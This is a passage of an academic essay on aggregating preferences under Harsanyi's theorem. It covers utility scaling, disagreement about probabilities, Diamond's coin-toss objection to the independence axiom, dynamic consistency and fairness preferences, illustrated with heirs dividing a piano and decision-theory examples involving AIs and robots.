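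The first theorem assumes the VNM axioms, strong Pareto and anonymity (it makes no difference who holds which preferences). It also assumes that preferences over unavailable options don't count, and that removing a comparable option never changes how society ranks the others. With enough conceivable options, only range scaling over the available options satisfies all of these conditions. Variance scaling fails the last one, as the city example showed. The second theorem allows some preferences over unavailable options to count but requires the ranking to be the same whatever is available, which leads to range scaling over all possible options. No method satisfies the VNM axioms, strong Pareto and anonymity while also ignoring preferences over unavailable options and keeping the ranking the same whatever is available.

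The choice of utility scale can change which policy is best. In Peitler and Schlag's pricing example, a monopolist is either allowed to charge students $20 and adults $35 or required to charge everyone $30. The single price cuts the students' gain from buying the product from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises the adults' gain from $61,250 to $80,000, so it gives the larger total gain in dollars. But if each person's utility is scaled over every price the firm could charge, the single price lowers a student's utility from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises an adult's only from 0.25 to about 0.33. Separate prices then give the higher total utility if there are equally many students and adults.

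Mori points out a further problem with range scaling. If a person's utility includes concern for other people, the size of that concern affects how society compares two of those others. Mori instead takes the weights from people's own trade-offs. Each person's self-regarding utility covers only what happens to them, and Mori assumes that everyone puts some positive weight on everyone's self-regarding utility. Society's weight on each of these utilities is the geometric mean of the weights people give it. The table adapts Mori's example to Alice, Bob and their cousin Carol.

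| | Weight on Alice | Weight on Bob | Weight on Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Carol | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Society | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

This rule violates Pareto. Suppose a plan lowers Alice's self-regarding utility by 1.05 units and raises Bob's and Carol's by 1 unit each. Alice is generous enough that her overall utility rises by 0.95, while Bob's and Carol's rise by 0.075 each. Society rejects the plan, because −1.05 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.05, even though all three people gain overall. Mori accepts such violations, but also warns that society would inherit people's prejudices and give extra weight to anyone with many friends.

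### When people disagree about the odds

So far everyone has accepted the same probabilities. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, shows what can happen when they don't. Two AIs find a locked safe, and each try at the combination costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 units of utility and could get 2 units by spending the dollar elsewhere. Each is 90 per cent sure that it knows the combination, but their combinations differ.

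Acting alone, each AI tries its own guess, because a try is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. If they merge into one agent whose probabilities are the average of theirs, that agent gives each guess a probability of 0.45. A try is then worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so the merged agent tries neither. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge. Dai concluded that two rational agents may be willing to merge only into an agent that standard decision theory counts as irrational.

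Averaging isn't the only source of the problem. Suppose Alice thinks it 90 per cent likely that the piano is a valuable antique, and Bob thinks it 10 per cent likely. The aunt also left some letters that only Alice wants. The executor could give Alice the letters if the piano is an antique, or give her a 90 per cent chance of them using a device whose odds nobody disputes. Alice is indifferent between these options and Bob doesn't care, so by Pareto indifference the executor must be indifferent too. If the executor gives Alice any weight, she must therefore think it 90 per cent likely that the piano is an antique. The same argument with the records that only Bob wants puts the executor's probability at 10 per cent if she gives him any weight. She can't hold both probabilities, so one of the heirs must have a weight of zero.

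Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, credits the general impossibility to Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995, 1998). To test whether it depends on people being too definite about their probabilities, Nakamura lets them regard many probability distributions as more or less plausible, and assumes that each person has a preference between some two outcomes that everyone else is indifferent between. The planner must still ignore somebody unless at least one distribution is among the most plausible for everyone, and a slight disagreement is enough to rule that out.

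Many economists blame the Pareto principle, since people may agree on a choice only because they disagree about the facts. Economists call such agreement spurious unanimity. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two thirds of voters are on their side. Everyone therefore welcomes a rule that requires a two-thirds majority, though at least one side must be wrong.

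The AIs' agreement to try the safe is of this kind. At most one guess is right, so the two tries together produce at most 3 units, while the two dollars would have produced 4 elsewhere. If we add up the AIs' utilities, the merged agent is right to leave the safe alone.

One response is to follow unanimous preferences only when everyone ranks the relevant outcomes in the same way, a principle from Danan and colleagues (2016). Society then adds utilities with non-negative weights, and each probability distribution it uses must be an average of distributions that individuals find plausible. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) builds on this by adding that if tastes agree and nobody thinks one option is at least as good as another, society shouldn't think so either. However we choose one plausible distribution from each person, society must then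 include some average of them among its own. This prevents society from discarding inconvenient opinions, but a society that holds many distributions often can't rank two options, so it gives up completeness.

Mori's replacement for Pareto has society defer to each person when only that person's outcome is at stake. A modified version allows people to have different beliefs, and society's probabilities are then a combination of individuals' probabilities, with weights that add up to one.

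Even a restricted principle can give the wrong result when people have different information. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) describes a race between three horses that two people think are equally likely to win. One person then learns privately that horse 1 can't run, and the other learns privately that horse 2 can't. Each now gives horse 3 an even chance of winning, so both are indifferent between a bet on horse 3 and a bet that pays if horse 1 or horse 2 wins. But if they combined their information, they would be certain that horse 3 will win.

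### Bets inside an agreement

The computer scientist Andrew Critch kept the Pareto principle and gave up fixed weights. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties, such as a couple buying a domestic robot or two nations building a powerful AI, who want one machine to act for them. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate the result with a robot that must divide a cake. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

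An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. A robot that sees the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights can't match that policy. If the weights add up to one, it splits the cake when Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour.

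Critch's theorem says that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, the robot always chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations so far) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations so far) × E₂[U₂].

P₁ is the probability that Alice's original beliefs gave to the robot's observations, given its actions, and E₁[U₁] is her expected utility under her updated beliefs. The symbols with a 2 are Bob's. Every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities from the whole policy. In those expectations, the utility from what the robot does with a red cake is multiplied by 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. With equal starting weights and a red cake, giving it all to Alice scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5, splitting it scores 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 1.5.

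If people share the same beliefs, they assign the same probabilities to what is observed, so their relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem. When beliefs differ, ten independent observations that each fitted Alice's beliefs nine times better than Bob's would multiply her weight relative to his by about 3.5 billion. Bob would have accepted this in advance because he expected the observations to favour him.

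The cake policy has the same flaw as trying the safe. Whatever the cake's colour, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, while a split gives them 40 in total, so at equal weights the bet loses 10. The case for respecting the policy is strongest when both people are free to walk away, because each then uses their own beliefs to decide whether to join. A benevolent outsider has much less reason to respect it. Critch and Russell also assume that the two people know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and they recognise that the agreement lasts only if the loser upholds it once the colour is known.

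### Who counts, and with which preferences

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed list of people, all of whom have preferences over every outcome, so it provides no way to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Ten people with a utility of 3 each have a total of 30, and twenty people with a utility of 1 each have a total of 20. Adding 2 to everyone's utility changes nobody's preferences, but it makes the totals 50 and 60, which reverses their order. With a fixed population, the same change would raise every total equally. Ranking by averages avoids the reversal, but totals and averages always rank outcomes the same way when the population is fixed, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

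If the list can change, people have a reason to change it. The executor sells the piano as long as Alice's side has less than 1.75 times Bob's weight, as it does when their weights are equal. If Alice could create a twin who shared all her preferences, including that the original Alice get the piano, her side would have twice Bob's weight and she would get it. Families and nations can grow only slowly, but anyone could quickly copy a computer program that had its own weight.

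The executor could close the list on a fixed date, but people born later would then count only as far as those on the list cared about them. She could also make copies share their original's weight. That would remove the reward for copying, but if the rule also applied to children, every birth would reduce the parents' weight.

Changes in preferences create similar incentives. Suppose the executor could persuade Bob that he would love Alice to have the piano and would hate to have it himself. Giving it to Alice would then score 2 by his new preferences, compared with 1.3 for the sale, so an executor who counts people's later preferences should persuade him. But giving it to Alice is the worst result for Bob by his old preferences. The executor could avoid this incentive by counting only the preferences people had at the start, but she would then ignore anything they had learned since. The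 theorem assigns each person one utility function and doesn't determine whether to use Bob's old preferences or his new ones.

Range scaling also gives people reasons to change or hide preferences. When the trek is on the list of holidays, Bob's dread of it widens the range of his utilities, so his other preferences count for less and the opera wins. If he came to dislike the trek no more than the opera, the lake would win. Bob therefore has a reason to overcome his fear or hide it, and Alice has a reason to make him more afraid.

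Peitler and Schlag deal with one kind of change by treating a person at different times as different people. They consider someone who divides a fixed budget over several periods, and they scale the utility of each period's self by its range. If no self cares about past consumption, the rule gives more weight to later consumption, because earlier selves can also look forward to it. Measuring the whole life by the first self's utility would violate strong Pareto, because moving consumption from the first period to the second can leave the first self indifferent and make the second better off.

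People may also be unsure what they want. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, give each person a set of possible utility functions and let them withhold judgement when those functions rank the options differently. Their companion principle to Pareto has the same effect on utilities as on beliefs. Whichever function we pick from each person's set, society's set must include some weighted sum of the functions we picked, provided all the functions rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way. So when people are more unsure, society has to keep more functions and is more often unable to decide.

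## Fair chances and the independence axiom

Suppose Alice and Bob agree about the odds, are sure of their preferences and will never change them. The executor would still rather toss a coin for the piano than give it outright to either heir, and she can't have that preference if she satisfies independence. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, turned this conflict into an objection to Harsanyi's theorem. According to Mongin and Pivato, the economist Robert Strotz had published much the same example in 1958, as a paradox about the just distribution of income.

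### Four premises in conflict

Let T be the coin toss. Applied to the piano, the objection shows that these four premises can't all be true:

1. Giving the piano to Alice and giving it to Bob are equally good: A ~ B.
2. Tossing the coin is strictly better than giving the piano to Alice outright: T ≻ A.
3. The toss is the lottery ½A + ½B, and nothing else about it matters.
4. The social ordering satisfies independence.

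Premises 1 and 4 together imply that A ~ ½A + ½B, as we saw when we mixed each of A and B half and half with A. By premise 3, ½A + ½B is T. So A ~ T, which contradicts premise 2.

Diamond and Sen still prefer the toss and give up independence, at least for choices on behalf of society, while Harsanyi keeps independence and denies that the toss is better. Broome and Karni dispute premise 3, and neither reply requires giving up independence. Broome includes the fairness of the procedure in the description of the outcome, so winning the piano in a toss is a different outcome from being handed it. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, treats the toss as a procedure and denies that one fair procedure is equivalent to a lottery between two unfair ones.

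Hardly anyone rejects premise 1, and doing so wouldn't help. If the executor thinks it slightly better for Bob to have the piano, then by independence the toss ranks between the two gifts, so she should give it to Bob outright. If she instead finds A and B impossible to compare, she gives up completeness and still can't rank the toss above A, because by independence the toss is at least as good as A only if B is.

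Someone who finds A and B equally good may toss a coin simply to choose between them. This attitude is consistent with independence and is easily mistaken for premise 2, which is stronger. If the toss would cost the estate a dollar, an executor who only wanted to break a tie would not pay, but one who accepts premise 2 might well do so. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, give a case in which the stronger attitude seems natural. A hospital has one donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think that the patient who goes without should at least have had a fair chance.

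The use of public lotteries is weaker evidence against the independence axiom than it seems. *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2009) lists military drafts, kidney machines and places at oversubscribed schools among the things that societies have allocated by lot. But Karni points out that a fair draft may improve the recruits' morale and the army's performance. Harsanyi can count those benefits like any others. The fairness objection to the axiom needs a case where a lottery is better even without such effects.

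Diamond's premises also conflict with a much weaker condition than independence. Comparing the toss with an outright gift to Alice, for each way the coin could land, shows the conflict.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | Alice gets the piano | Bob gets the piano |
| Give it to Alice | Alice gets the piano | Alice gets the piano |

The toss and the gift have the same result on heads and equally good results on tails. State dominance is the condition that if one option's result is at least as good as another's however chance turns out, then that option is at least as good overall. Applied in both directions, it implies that the toss is exactly as good as the gift. Many theories that drop independence to allow for the preferences of Allais's gamblers still satisfy state dominance. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss one such theory, rank-dependent utility, which can give extra weight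 to a gamble's worst results. A planner who applies it to society's options still can't prefer the toss. So Diamond's supporters can't defend that preference just by pointing out that people often violate independence when they gamble for themselves. They also have to reject state dominance, which most of those gamblers would accept.

### Higher standards for people who act for others

Harsanyi replied in 1975, in part, that people who act for others, and especially for a whole society, must meet "higher standards of rationality" than people who manage their own affairs. This has some plausibility, since a man who bets his savings on a hunch is mostly risking his own comfort, while an executor who did the same with an estate would have to answer to the heirs. If independence is a requirement of rationality, acting for Alice and Bob doesn't exempt anyone from it.

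In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, published the following year, Sen was willing to grant the obligation, but asked why independence should be a higher standard than a rule that takes account of how people got what they got. An ethical judgement about a policy may depend on the fairness of the process as well as on the outcomes, and Sen thought Harsanyi had taken little notice of this.

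Sen is right that Harsanyi's remark about standards assumes what it needs to prove. But the rejoinder shows only that the independence axiom needs some other defence, not that a rational planner may violate it. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, Harsanyi (1978) still treated the axioms as inescapable for policy decisions.

A conversation that Sen invented for the same paper helps to explain why the coin toss is a harder problem for Harsanyi than inequality is. One speaker compares social state x, in which two people have welfare levels of 5 and 2, with state y, in which they have 10 and 0. The speaker prefers x, although its total is 7 and y's is 10. This preference need not violate any of the VNM axioms, because the numbers that represent the speaker's choices under risk can differ from the welfare levels. If they are, say, 7 and 4 in x and 10 and 0 in y, x has the higher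 total, 11 to 10. So someone can dislike unequal outcomes and still add up VNM utilities. But no choice of numbers can make the toss better than both A and B, because its value is always the average of theirs.

### The great lottery of life

Harsanyi also doubted that randomising adds value, and argued that even if it did, another lottery would be superfluous because the "great lottery of life" has already given every child an equal chance of being each person. The impartial observer likewise has an equal chance of being anyone when ranking social outcomes. Grant and colleagues set out the observer's chances in a table, which looks like this for the piano.

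| The observer's chance of being | Piano goes to Alice | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, with the piano | ½ | ¼ |
| Alice, without it | 0 | ¼ |
| Bob, with the piano | 0 | ¼ |
| Bob, without it | ½ | ¼ |
| Either of them, with the piano | ½ | ½ |

If the observer cares only about the total chance of ending up with the piano, the toss makes no difference. But an observer might also care how that chance is divided. When the piano goes to Alice without a toss, the observer's even chance comes entirely from the possibility of being Alice, and Bob has no chance. With the toss, the observer has a chance of the piano whichever person they turn out to be.

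Grant and colleagues call the imaginary lottery over identities "accidents of birth" and the real lottery over outcomes "life chances". They show that an observer can satisfy independence for accidents of birth, accept each person's own preferences over life chances, which also satisfy independence, and still prefer the toss. Harsanyi's result also requires independence to hold for lotteries that mix the two kinds of chance, which makes the observer treat accidents of birth and life chances as equally good.

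Harsanyi's argument therefore works only for someone who already thinks the two are equivalent, and there is good reason to doubt that they are. Suppose an executor settles every such case in favour of the person whose name comes first in the alphabet. If Bob complains, she can tell him that he might have been born as Alice. But nobody drew lots before they were born. The imaginary lottery is a way of making the observer impartial, and it gave Bob no actual chance. Harsanyi could reply that when A and B are equally good, alphabetical order is an acceptable way to choose. That reply is consistent, but it rests on the judgement that Diamond finds unfair, so the great lottery does not settle their disagreement.

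### The mother who is asked to toss again

A better defence of independence appeals to consistency over time. If the executor prefers tossing the coin to giving Alice the piano, she faces a problem when Alice wins the toss. She is now about to give Alice the piano, even though she has said that tossing the coin is better.

Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) describes a mother in this position. She has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either one outright. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin then argues that his mother should toss again, because she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, which she is about to do. The mother replies that he has had his chance.

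Most parents would give the same answer, and it seems fair. If the mother allows one repeat when Benjamin loses, his chance of the treat rises from 1/2 to 3/4. With two repeats it is 7/8. She could offer Abigail the same privilege, but then whoever had just lost could always ask for another toss, and nobody would ever get the treat.

The defender of independence wants to know what entitles her to stop. To make the problem more vivid, suppose the children's uncle owns the only coin in the house and charges a dollar a toss. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which looks good to the person making it, that leaves the person worse off for nothing. The one for the mother goes like this:

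1. She prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, strongly enough to pay a dollar for it, and likewise for giving it to Benjamin.
2. She pays the dollar, and the coin comes up for Abigail.
3. The chance that Benjamin had is over, so it no longer matters. Her preferences now depend only on what can still happen.
4. What can still happen is what could have happened at the start. She can give Abigail the treat, or she can pay a dollar for a toss. So she pays again.
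5. The same reasoning applies after every toss, whoever wins, so she goes on paying.

After ten tosses she is ten dollars poorer and each child has an even chance, which the first toss had already given them for one dollar. Step 3 assumes that past chances don't matter. Without that assumption, there is no reason to think that she has the same preferences after the toss as before.

A mother who looks ahead can avoid the worst of this even if she accepts step 3. Suppose the uncle will toss the coin at most three times. She knows she will buy the last toss whatever happens in the first two, so the first two would be a waste of money, and she buys only one. Consistent planning means predicting one's own later choices and picking the best plan that one will actually carry out. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, traces it to Strotz, who also anticipated Diamond's example,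 and notes that people usually treat it as a game between a person's successive selves.

But looking ahead doesn't protect her completely. Suppose the first toss is free and the uncle will offer a second one for a dollar. She foresees that she will buy it, so the free toss will end up costing her a dollar. If he now offers to go home after the first toss in return for 50 cents, she should accept. She then pays 50 cents for one fair toss, which she could have had for nothing by standing by its result.

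### Hammond's argument

Mongin (2019), in *Interview of Peter J. Hammond*, covers a more general argument that doesn't depend on anyone paying for anything. The economist Peter Hammond derived independence from what look like modest principles about making decisions in stages. In outline:

1. Only consequences count. If two decision problems make the same lotteries over outcomes available, the chooser should end up with the same lottery in both, even if one problem unfolds in stages and the other doesn't.
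2. The past is closed. Once chance has ruled some possibilities out, the chooser should decide among those that remain as if the problem had begun there.
3. Plans hold. What the chooser plans to do at a later stage is what she will do when she gets there.
4. Now suppose she prefers p to q. With probability α, a device will let her choose between p and q. Otherwise it will give her a third lottery, r.
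5. If she gets to choose, she will choose p, by step 2.
6. So at the start she plans to choose p, by step 3, and this plan amounts to the mixture αp + (1−α)r. The plan to choose q would have been αq + (1−α)r.
7. By step 1, she must also prefer the first mixture to the second when she chooses between them directly, with no stages. This is what independence requires.

Step 2 is the principle that past chances no longer matter. Economists often call this principle "consequentialism", although someone can judge actions by their consequences without accepting it.

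In the piano case, suppose that Alice gets the piano if the coin lands heads, and the executor decides who gets it if the coin lands tails. If, on tails, she decides as though the problem had begun there, she is indifferent between Alice and Bob, because A and B are equally good. So at the start she must also be indifferent between giving Alice the piano whatever happens and holding the fair toss, which gives it to Alice on heads and to Bob on tails. An executor who values the toss thinks that on tails the piano should go to Bob because on heads it would have gone to Alice, but Step 2 requires her to ignore that reason.

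The mothers in the last few paragraphs break with Hammond's principles in different ways. A mother who plans to toss once but gives in to Benjamin every time breaks step 3, because she doesn't do what she planned. One who foresees this and pays the uncle 50 cents to leave breaks step 1, because a free toss was available and she would have picked it in a direct choice. Both lose money for nothing. Machina's mother, who says that Benjamin has had his chance, breaks step 2 without losing any money.

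Mongin and Pivato note that in the early 1980s Hammond used the link between consistency over time and expected utility to defend judging policies by their final outcomes, and in particular by the total utility in each outcome. His defense also depends on step 2. Someone who thinks that a fair chance can matter after it has been lost has no reason to accept that step.

### What it costs to keep to the plan

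Machina replies that a risk someone has already borne is gone because it has been used up, but is still relevant. Benjamin had an even chance of the treat, and that chance was his share. After the toss, the mother prefers giving Abigail the treat to tossing again. This is consistent because her situation has changed, and she needs no willpower to refuse Benjamin another toss.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a different version, known as resolute choice. On this view, the mother might prefer a second toss if she considered the matter afresh, but she keeps to her plan because it was the best plan when she made it. If she would prefer another toss now, she needs a reason to defer to a plan she made five minutes ago, which she doesn't need on Machina's version. She can answer that she does better by being someone who keeps to such plans, since otherwise she would be paying the uncle.

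Either way, the executor has to keep track of the past. Suppose she dies and her replacement finds the piano still in the aunt's house, labelled with Alice's name. If only the future mattered, the new executor could treat the choice as open. Instead she has to find out whether the label records the result of a toss or the first executor's whim. Two executors with the same options, and the same beliefs about what each option will lead to, may have to choose differently because of what happened earlier. This burden is small for one piano but large in a long series of decisions, because nobody can solve a later part of the problem without knowing which chances people had before.

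The executor also has to decide which past chances count. The mother says the toss has already given Benjamin his due, and Harsanyi says the same about the chance, in his great lottery, of having been born as somebody else. Anyone who uses Machina's reply needs to explain why a real toss counts and an imagined one doesn't, which is easy, since only the real toss gave Benjamin a way to win. It is harder to decide which real chances count. Perhaps Alice won a toss for the aunt's clock last year, or the aunt once drew lots for the piano and then changed her mind. The executor needs some view about which of these were chances at the thing that Alice and Bob now both have a claim to.

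In Karni's version of the story, the mother has one ticket to Disney World. She can toss the coin alone in another room and announce the winner, or toss it in front of both children. Karni finds it conceivable that she would prefer to toss it in front of them, even though Benjamin's chance is the same either way. If she prefers the open toss because the children can see that it is fair, then part of what she values is what they know and how they feel about it, and she can count those things among the results. Someone who rejects independence because of the chances themselves should think the secret toss just as good, at least if nobody is upset, and that may be harder to believe than Diamond's original example.

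Finally, anybody can give this reply. A gambler who violates independence in Allais's case can also avoid the money pump by saying that past risks matter to him, and so can someone whose preferences change for no reason. Keeping to a plan shows that a person can violate independence without losing money, but it doesn't show that the preferences behind the plan make sense. To show that, the mother needs a reason why Benjamin's lost chance matters. Her reason is that both children had an equal claim to something only one of them could have, and the toss was the most she could give to both. Consistency over time gives her no reason to abandon this view, but if she holds it, she must take past chances into account in later choices.

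### Recent arguments about society's preferences

Harsanyi inferred that society must satisfy independence because rational individuals do. In *Fairness and utilitarianism without independence*, Ma and Safra (2017) reject that inference. They agree with Sen that principles for society should rest on social norms, such as fairness between people. Their theorem nonetheless leads to utilitarianism.

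They return to the impartial observer and replace independence with a mild principle of fair procedure. Suppose the observer, with an equal chance of being anyone, finds two policies equally good, and at least two people disagree about which is better. Then choosing between the policies by lot must be at least as good as either. The principle allows the coin toss to be better than giving Alice the piano but doesn't require it. They also assume that when a policy affects only one person, the observer must follow that person's preferences, and they agree with Harsanyi that an accident of birth is worth as much as a life chance. Together with a requirement of impartiality, these conditions imply that the observer must add up people's expected utilities. The impartiality requirement includes the debatable assumption that it is equally good to be any person with an enormous fortune, and equally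 bad to be any person with an enormous debt.

One could take the theorem as support for Harsanyi, since it reaches his conclusion from a premise that seems to favor coin tosses. But it also shows that Diamond's side has to deny that accidents of birth and life chances are equivalent. As Ma and Safra point out, a society that regards them as equivalent can't strictly prefer fair procedures. Dropping independence while keeping the equivalence therefore isn't enough to justify the toss. Since the equivalence is the weak point of the argument from the great lottery, a supporter of the toss can give it up without much regret.

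Bradley and Stefánsson instead assume that Diamond was right about the toss and ask what else one then has to believe about people's attitudes to risk and society's attitude to inequality. Suppose the prize is $100 instead of a piano. Let c be the sum that each person finds exactly as good as an even chance of winning. Let e be the sum for which the planner judges that both people having e is exactly as good as one having $100 and the other nothing. If the planner respects people's unanimous judgements about their own prospects, the toss is as good as giving each of them c. Giving the $100 to one person outright is as good as giving each of them e. So the planner prefers the toss exactly when c is larger than e.

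Harsanyi's planner is indifferent because c and e are equal. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of the dollars they get. A 50% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 5, so c is $25. The planner adds utilities, and $100 for one person and nothing for the other gives a total of 10. Giving both people $25 gives the same total, so e is also $25. A planner who dislikes inequality more might set e at $16, and would then toss the coin.

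One could instead keep the planner's attitude to inequality fixed and suppose that people value chances differently. If an even chance of the kidney were worth 0.6 of a kidney to each patient, the toss would be worth 1.2, and even a planner who just added up the value of people's prospects would prefer it. But people who dislike risk tend to value an even chance at less than half a kidney. If each patient values it at only 0.4, the toss is worth 0.8, and the same planner should give the kidney to one of them without tossing. Bradley and Stefánsson find that rank-dependent utility generally has this difficulty. It can recommend the toss only if people's attitudes to risk and the planner's attitude to inequality happen to combine in a particular way, which seems a poor explanation of why the toss is fair.

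They favour their own theory, chance-sensitive utility, in which both people and the planner can care about chances for their own sake, as they might care about money or health. A planner who wants people to have equal shares of what they value can then also want them to have equal chances, and will toss the coin whatever the patients' attitudes to risk. This is the most natural of the explanations they consider, because Bob's complaint is that he had no chance, which has little to do with his attitude to gambling. But if a chance is one of the things a person can have, it is much less clear that A fully describes an outcome, since A leaves out how Alice came to get the piano.

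## People who value fairness for its own sake

In Diamond's objection, the executor wants to be fair, and Alice and Bob might not care how she decides. But people often care about fairness, and an executor who follows their preferences then has to take that into account. Harsanyi's theorem still applies to Alice and Bob if they dislike unequal results, but not if they care about the chances themselves.

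### Disliking unequal results

Let a be Alice's share and b Bob's, measured so that having the piano counts as 1 and having nothing counts as 0. Suppose that each of them wants a larger share but also dislikes any gap between the two shares:

Alice's utility = a − k|a − b|
Bob's utility = b − k|a − b|

The number k is the penalty for each unit of the gap. In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a well-known formula of this kind, with a larger penalty for having less than the other person than for having more.

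These preferences can satisfy all four VNM axioms, because the axioms don't restrict what a person may care about in an outcome. The gap is part of outcome A, so Alice can give A a utility that reflects it and take expected values as before. Here are the results for k = 0.3, including an extra option in which a dealer buys the piano cheaply and each heir gets money worth 0.3 of a piano.

| | Alice gets it (A) | Bob gets it (B) | Coin toss | Cheap sale |
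|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's utility | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Bob's utility | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

As before, the coin toss ties with the two gifts when the weights are equal and loses to one of them when the weights are unequal. The gap is equally wide whoever wins, so tossing a coin doesn't reduce it. In *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, Fudenberg and Levine (2011) examined five leading models of people's concern for fairness, including Fehr and Schmidt's. None of them makes a fair chance valuable if people maximise the expected value of its formula.

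The dislike of gaps does affect other choices. The cheap sale has the highest total, although it wastes two fifths of the piano's value. If k were above ½, both heirs would rather let the piano rot in storage than toss a coin for it, since each would expect ½ − k from the toss and 0 from storage. People who dislike gaps also prefer to win or lose together, so a weighted sum of their utilities ranks that arrangement higher. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's fruit example relied on people not caring whether they win or lose together.

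### Does this count fairness twice?

Alice's and Bob's utilities each include the penalty for the gap, so it enters the total twice. It should count twice, because both of them mind the gap. If the executor left out the penalties and added up only the shares, the toss would score 1 and the cheap sale 0.6, so she would toss the coin even though both heirs prefer the sale.

The executor double counts the gap between the heirs if she adds her own penalty for it, because their utilities already include their concern about it. Suppose the dealer halves his offer, so that each heir would get 0.15 from the sale. Both now prefer the toss, which is worth 0.2 to each of them. If the executor subtracts a further 0.3 for the gap from their total of 0.4, she values the toss at 0.1 and the sale at 0.3, so she chooses the sale against both heirs' wishes. If she accepts Harsanyi's premises, she can count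 the gap only to the extent that the heirs care about it.

Other people's opinions are harder to deal with. Suppose a thousand neighbours each dislike the gap by 0.001. The total for the toss falls from 0.4 to −0.6, so an executor who weights everyone equally leaves the piano to rot, though both heirs would rather toss for it. This doesn't violate any Pareto condition, since the neighbours disagree with the heirs. In the 1970s the philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting preferences about what other people get, because the weight of a person's interests then depends on how many others favour them. It seems reasonable to ignore the neighbours and still count the heirs' own dislike of the gap, but the theorem gives no basis for this because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of preference.

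### When everyone prefers the toss

Alice and Bob might instead apply the same formula to their prospects, so that each values a lottery at their own expected share minus k times the gap between the two expected shares. If k is 0.6, giving the piano to Alice is worth 0.4 to her and −0.6 to Bob. The toss gives each of them an expected share of ½ with no gap, so it is worth 0.5 to both. Each would therefore rather toss for the piano than simply have it.

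Preferences of this kind can affect more than coin tosses between a winner and a loser. Fudenberg and Levine describe someone who would take $8 for themselves and $5 for another person over $7 each. Suppose this choice matters only if a coin lands tails, and on heads they get $1,000 and the other person gets nothing. They might then prefer $7 each on tails, to make up a little for the other person getting nothing on heads. This violates independence, because the result on heads is the same either way.

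Let T be the toss, ½A + ½B, and suppose everyone strictly prefers T to both of its results, A and B. Then the executor can't satisfy both independence and ex ante Pareto.

1. By ex ante Pareto, society strictly prefers T to A and T to B.
2. T is B mixed half and half with A, and A is A mixed half and half with A. By independence, T ≻ A therefore implies B ≻ A.
3. T is also A mixed half and half with B, and B is B mixed half and half with B. By independence, T ≻ B therefore implies A ≻ B.
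4. Society can't strictly prefer each of A and B to the other.

The proof doesn't use completeness or continuity, so the executor can't avoid its conclusion by declaring A and B incomparable. Steps 2 to 4 also apply to Alice and Bob, so each of them violates independence if they have these preferences. One premise of Harsanyi's theorem is then false, so this case isn't a counterexample to the theorem.

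This case is more awkward for Harsanyi's side than Diamond's example. In Diamond's example, one could tell the executor that her taste for fair procedures was a mistake and that she shouldn't impose it on the heirs. Now the heirs share that taste, so an executor who follows the independence axiom has to override all of them. She can say that their preferences are irrational, but she then needs an argument for independence that would persuade people who care about chances.

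Such unanimity may be rare, since it fails if Alice would rather just have the piano. But under strong Pareto, a single person can cause the same problem. Suppose the aunt wanted a bench named after one of her two late brothers. Alice thinks each brother should have an equal chance, and everyone else is indifferent. Strong Pareto then requires society to prefer a coin toss to choosing either name outright, which independence forbids.

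### Giving up expected utility for individuals

Perhaps preferences can still be combined if we don't require anyone to maximise expected utility. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) start from a single ranking of prospects that applies to everybody. A prospect lists the ways one person's life might go and the probability of each. The ranking may violate completeness, continuity and independence. They prove that it still determines exactly one social ordering that satisfies three weak axioms about unanimity and impartiality. In effect, society ranks lotteries as an impartial observer like Harsanyi's would.

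This leaves society indifferent about whether to hold the toss because, as in the great lottery of life, the observer has the same chance of getting the piano either way. A prospect describes only what may happen to one person, so it can't capture a preference about how chances are shared, unless being denied a chance makes that person's own life worse.

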